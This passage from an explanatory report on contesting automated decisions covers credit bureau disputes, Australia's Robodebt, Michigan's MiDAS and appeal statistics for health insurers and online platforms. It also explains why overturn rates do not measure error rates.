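3. The company replied with a two-digit code meaning that the entry was accurate, or that Equifax should change or delete it.
4. Equifax kept, changed or deleted the entry according to that reply.

The CFPB called this process "almost entirely automated". In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the reply without review, even if it held documents that contradicted the reply. Its staff didn't look at most of the documents people uploaded. When they did look at a document, they applied strict, unpublished criteria and could reject a reliable one because it showed only part of an account number. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

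The person could show that an entry was false, but the company that had supplied the entry usually decided whether it was true, so in proof-system terms the prover was also the verifier.

The order also describes a coding mistake that led Equifax to send lenders inaccurate credit scores. Nobody could have found this error by reading their file, because the mistake was in the calculation. Finding it would have taken the formula or a second program to recompute the score.

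ProPublica (2026) describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed in a letter that she didn't owe it. She disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she sent the letter by certified mail, TransUnion answered with a postcard saying that it didn't believe the request had come from her. She sued the bureaus in January 2026. As an accountant, she was well equipped to check her credit file, but finding and documenting the error had not been enough to get it removed.

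Staffing may explain part of this. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries in 2021. If they had handled every entry themselves, each would have had about 222,000 that year, or one every 32 seconds over 2,000 working hours. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

The bureaus don't publish the outcomes of disputes that people send them directly. The nearest official figures cover complaints to the CFPB, most of which come from people who say they have already tried to resolve the problem with the company. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025. Of the complaints they received, companies closed 40% with a correction or other non-monetary relief and 51% with only an explanation. They gave most of the rest an administrative response, for example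 because they suspected fraud.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many complaints were justified. The CFPB warns that companies used different definitions of relief, and that credit repair firms submit huge numbers of complaints, some of them about accurate entries. ProPublica found that Experian's rate of relief fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025, while Equifax, which had to reform its process under the order, showed no similar drop. One Texan complained to all three bureaus about the same fraudulent account, and only Equifax provided relief. So the outcome of a complaint depends partly on which bureau receives it and how closely a regulator is watching.

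Consumers and credit bureaus don't always agree on whether a dispute took place. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people complaining about each bureau said they had already disputed the problem. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed one at least as often as consumers reported one. Some people may have misremembered or complained through a third party, but a dated receipt for each dispute would settle many of these disagreements, so audit trails are useful for appeals as well as decisions.

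### Robodebt

In 2015, the Australian government launched a scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Officials could compare the income people reported when they claimed with the income employers reported to the tax office. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

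Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the employer's figure was a total for a longer period. According to barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights if the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the mismatch or agreed with the employer's figure. It then calculated a debt from those averages.

Suppose a casual worker earns 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claims benefits only when there is no work. The employer correctly reports 26,000 for the year. Averaging that total gives 1,000 for every fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden 13,000 of income while on benefits. If the department asks the worker to confirm the annual total, an honest worker will say it is right and be charged a debt they do not owe.

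The debt could be wrong even if every figure in the file was accurate, because the fault was in the averaging rule. An Austaxpolicy article, whose writer had prepared a report on averaging for the later royal commission, points out that the method suited students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A letter listing the income assigned to each fortnight would have exposed the problem, since the casual worker would have seen 1,000 beside weeks in which they had earned nothing.

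The department's letters contained much less than that. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the letters didn't state why or how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no contact number. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* quotes similar findings from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. The Ombudsman thought the department should have explained averaging to people.

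The burden of proof fell on recipients, who often had to find bank statements and payslips from several years earlier to disprove a debt, although the department had the power to demand those records itself. The royal commission, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, called it unreasonable to make people establish their earnings from up to five years back when nobody had told them to expect this. Checking was therefore hardest for people who had thrown away old payslips or whose employers had closed.

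The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the system's debts between November 2016 and March 2017. Its April 2017 report found that poor transparency and communication had affected the quality of decisions (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017). The department improved the system in response, but clearer letters could only help people correct their own debts, and averaging continued until November 2019. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, ministers dismissed warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years, and the scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful.

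The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The 331 complaints to the Ombudsman amount to fewer than one for every thousand people who paid, though they cover only five months and one of several places to complain. An organisation that judges its system by the number of complaints could miss an error of this size.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency also spread people's income over weeks in which they hadn't earned it, then used software called MiDAS to accuse them of fraud. Between October 2013 and 2015, MiDAS made many of these fraud findings without any employee reviewing the case. Some of the accused sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. The case was at an early stage, so the judges had to take the claimants' account as true.

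According to that account, when a claim didn't match an employer's records, the agency sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. The questions covered whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, but the agency didn't explain what had made it suspicious. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the software found that they had committed fraud, and they had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

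If people had been shown an income figure for each week, they could have compared it with their payslips. The questions about intent contained nothing they could check, so an honest person could answer them without learning what the agency had got wrong.

Michigan's agency later reviewed about 22,000 of its own cases in which the software had made the finding alone, and concluded that about 93% of the findings were wrong. Because the review didn't depend on people appealing, this figure is much closer to an error rate than most of the figures that organisations publish.

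### Appeals against health insurers and online platforms

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. For many treatments, the doctor must first get the insurer's approval. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

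Online platforms handle far more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account, first with the platform and then with an independent settlement body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. According to the blogger Maynard, the largest platforms that disclosed outcomes in their reports for the second half of 2025 reversed 39.1%. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that platforms previously reported in different formats and categories, so the rise from 30% may not be real.

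| Decisions | Appeals | Reversed at least partly | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of 4.1 million denials | 80.7% | Some insurers use AI to review requests; no breakdown |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% of denials | 28.7% | No breakdown |
| Platforms, internal appeals since the Act applied | 165 million | 30% | No breakdown |
| Platforms, internal appeals, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million decided | 39.1% | No breakdown |
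| Platforms, settlement bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes | 52% of closed cases | No breakdown |

None of these figures can show whether automated decisions are worse than human ones. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when a decision was automated and to have qualified staff supervise internal appeals, but the totals combine automated and human decisions. The insurance data have a similar gap, and also omit which treatments the insurers refused.

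A user whose post is removed usually knows what it contained, so they have the main piece of evidence from the start. They have a right to an independent review, but the body that carries it out may not have that evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the settlement bodies, reports that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs to review the decision.

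### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 of the appeals succeed. Even if the insurer decides every appeal correctly, this establishes only that 80 denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 900, so the error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if those 900 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

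In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of those appeals that succeed,

lowest possible error rate = a × r

highest possible error rate = 1 − a × (1 − r)

These limits are 9.3% and 97.8% for Medicare Advantage in 2024, and 1.8% and 95.4% for traditional Medicare in 2022. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the higher overturn rate in Medicare Advantage (80.7%, compared with 28.7% in traditional Medicare) doesn't establish that the private insurers' denials were wrong more often. The Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions the platforms made, so readers can't calculate even these wide limits for them.

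How well the overturn rate estimates the error rate for all denials depends on who appeals. If patients and doctors appeal mainly when they have strong evidence, the other denials are more likely to have been right. But some people with good cases will be too ill to appeal or won't understand the refusal. Insurers' appeal rates range from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser had the lowest overturn rate, 51.0%, but so few of its denials were appealed that its error rate for all denials could be anything from about 1% to 99%.

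Even the limits are valid only if a reversal means the denial was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The insurer might then have decided correctly on the file it had and reversed the denial when the missing documents arrived. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the denial could have been epistemically correct but normatively wrong. The patient should have had the treatment either way, but here the remedy would be a clearer request for documents rather than a better decision rule.

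An organisation can narrow the range with little work by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose the insurer reviews 100 of the 900 and finds that 20 were wrong. That suggests about 180 errors among the 900, which makes 260 with the 80 already known, or 26%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 20% and 34%, instead of between 8% and 98%. If the insurer printed that rate on its refusals, patients would also have the figure they most need when deciding whether to appeal.

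Similarly, the FTC's credit study started from a random group of people, most of whom would never have disputed anything, so its 21% figure is better evidence of the accuracy of credit files than millions of complaints are.

### What affected people ask for

Interviews can show what people want to know about a system, but that may not be what they would need to find an error. Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions from their 24 interviews into the XAI (explainable AI) Novice Question Bank. The largest group, 187 questions, was about how the system worked, including its features, limits and mistakes. Another 89 were about its use in practice, 69 about its background, such as why anyone wanted it, and 43 about data.

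People's questions also changed after they saw examples. For the first 15 minutes they asked whatever came to mind, and for the next 15 they had a list of sample questions written for AI specialists. Most questions about data, and all questions about how reliable the predictions were, came only after people had seen the list. Before that, people did ask about mistakes, and those discussing the employment predictor often asked which facts about a job-seeker it used.

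These participants had no file of their own to inspect, but the result suggests that an agency shouldn't wait for people to request the data behind a decision.

Many people who contest a benefit decision do so through an adviser. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design a tool for understanding and challenging a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and interactive ways to explore the model's predictions, which are close to Stewart's proposed what-if queries. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to follow and written with regard for how upsetting the information could be for a client.

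The researchers found that explanations could help counsellors find grounds for a challenge and discuss them with clients. However, the study was about designing the tool, and counsellors could like the tool but still be unable to get a wrong flag removed. The researchers concluded that human intervention remains crucial and that contesting a decision involves the counsellor, the client and the agency.

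*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), a study at Delft University of Technology, measured how fair a fictional loan process seemed to 267 people. The researchers varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a right to appeal, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home.

Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Human oversight and the purpose of the loan had no detectable effect on either rating. Exploratory results suggest that oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. Even with a right to appeal, some people gave low ratings to their chance to be heard and to influence the outcome.

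Perceived fairness matters because people who think a process is unfair may not trust or use it. But participants in this experiment did not have to find a mistake, and their ratings don't show whether they could. A fluent explanation might raise the fairness score while making a wrong refusal easier to accept, as the verdicts did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. To measure how well people find errors, researchers would have to give them loan files with known mistakes and record how many they caught, how long they took and how often they objected to a correct decision.
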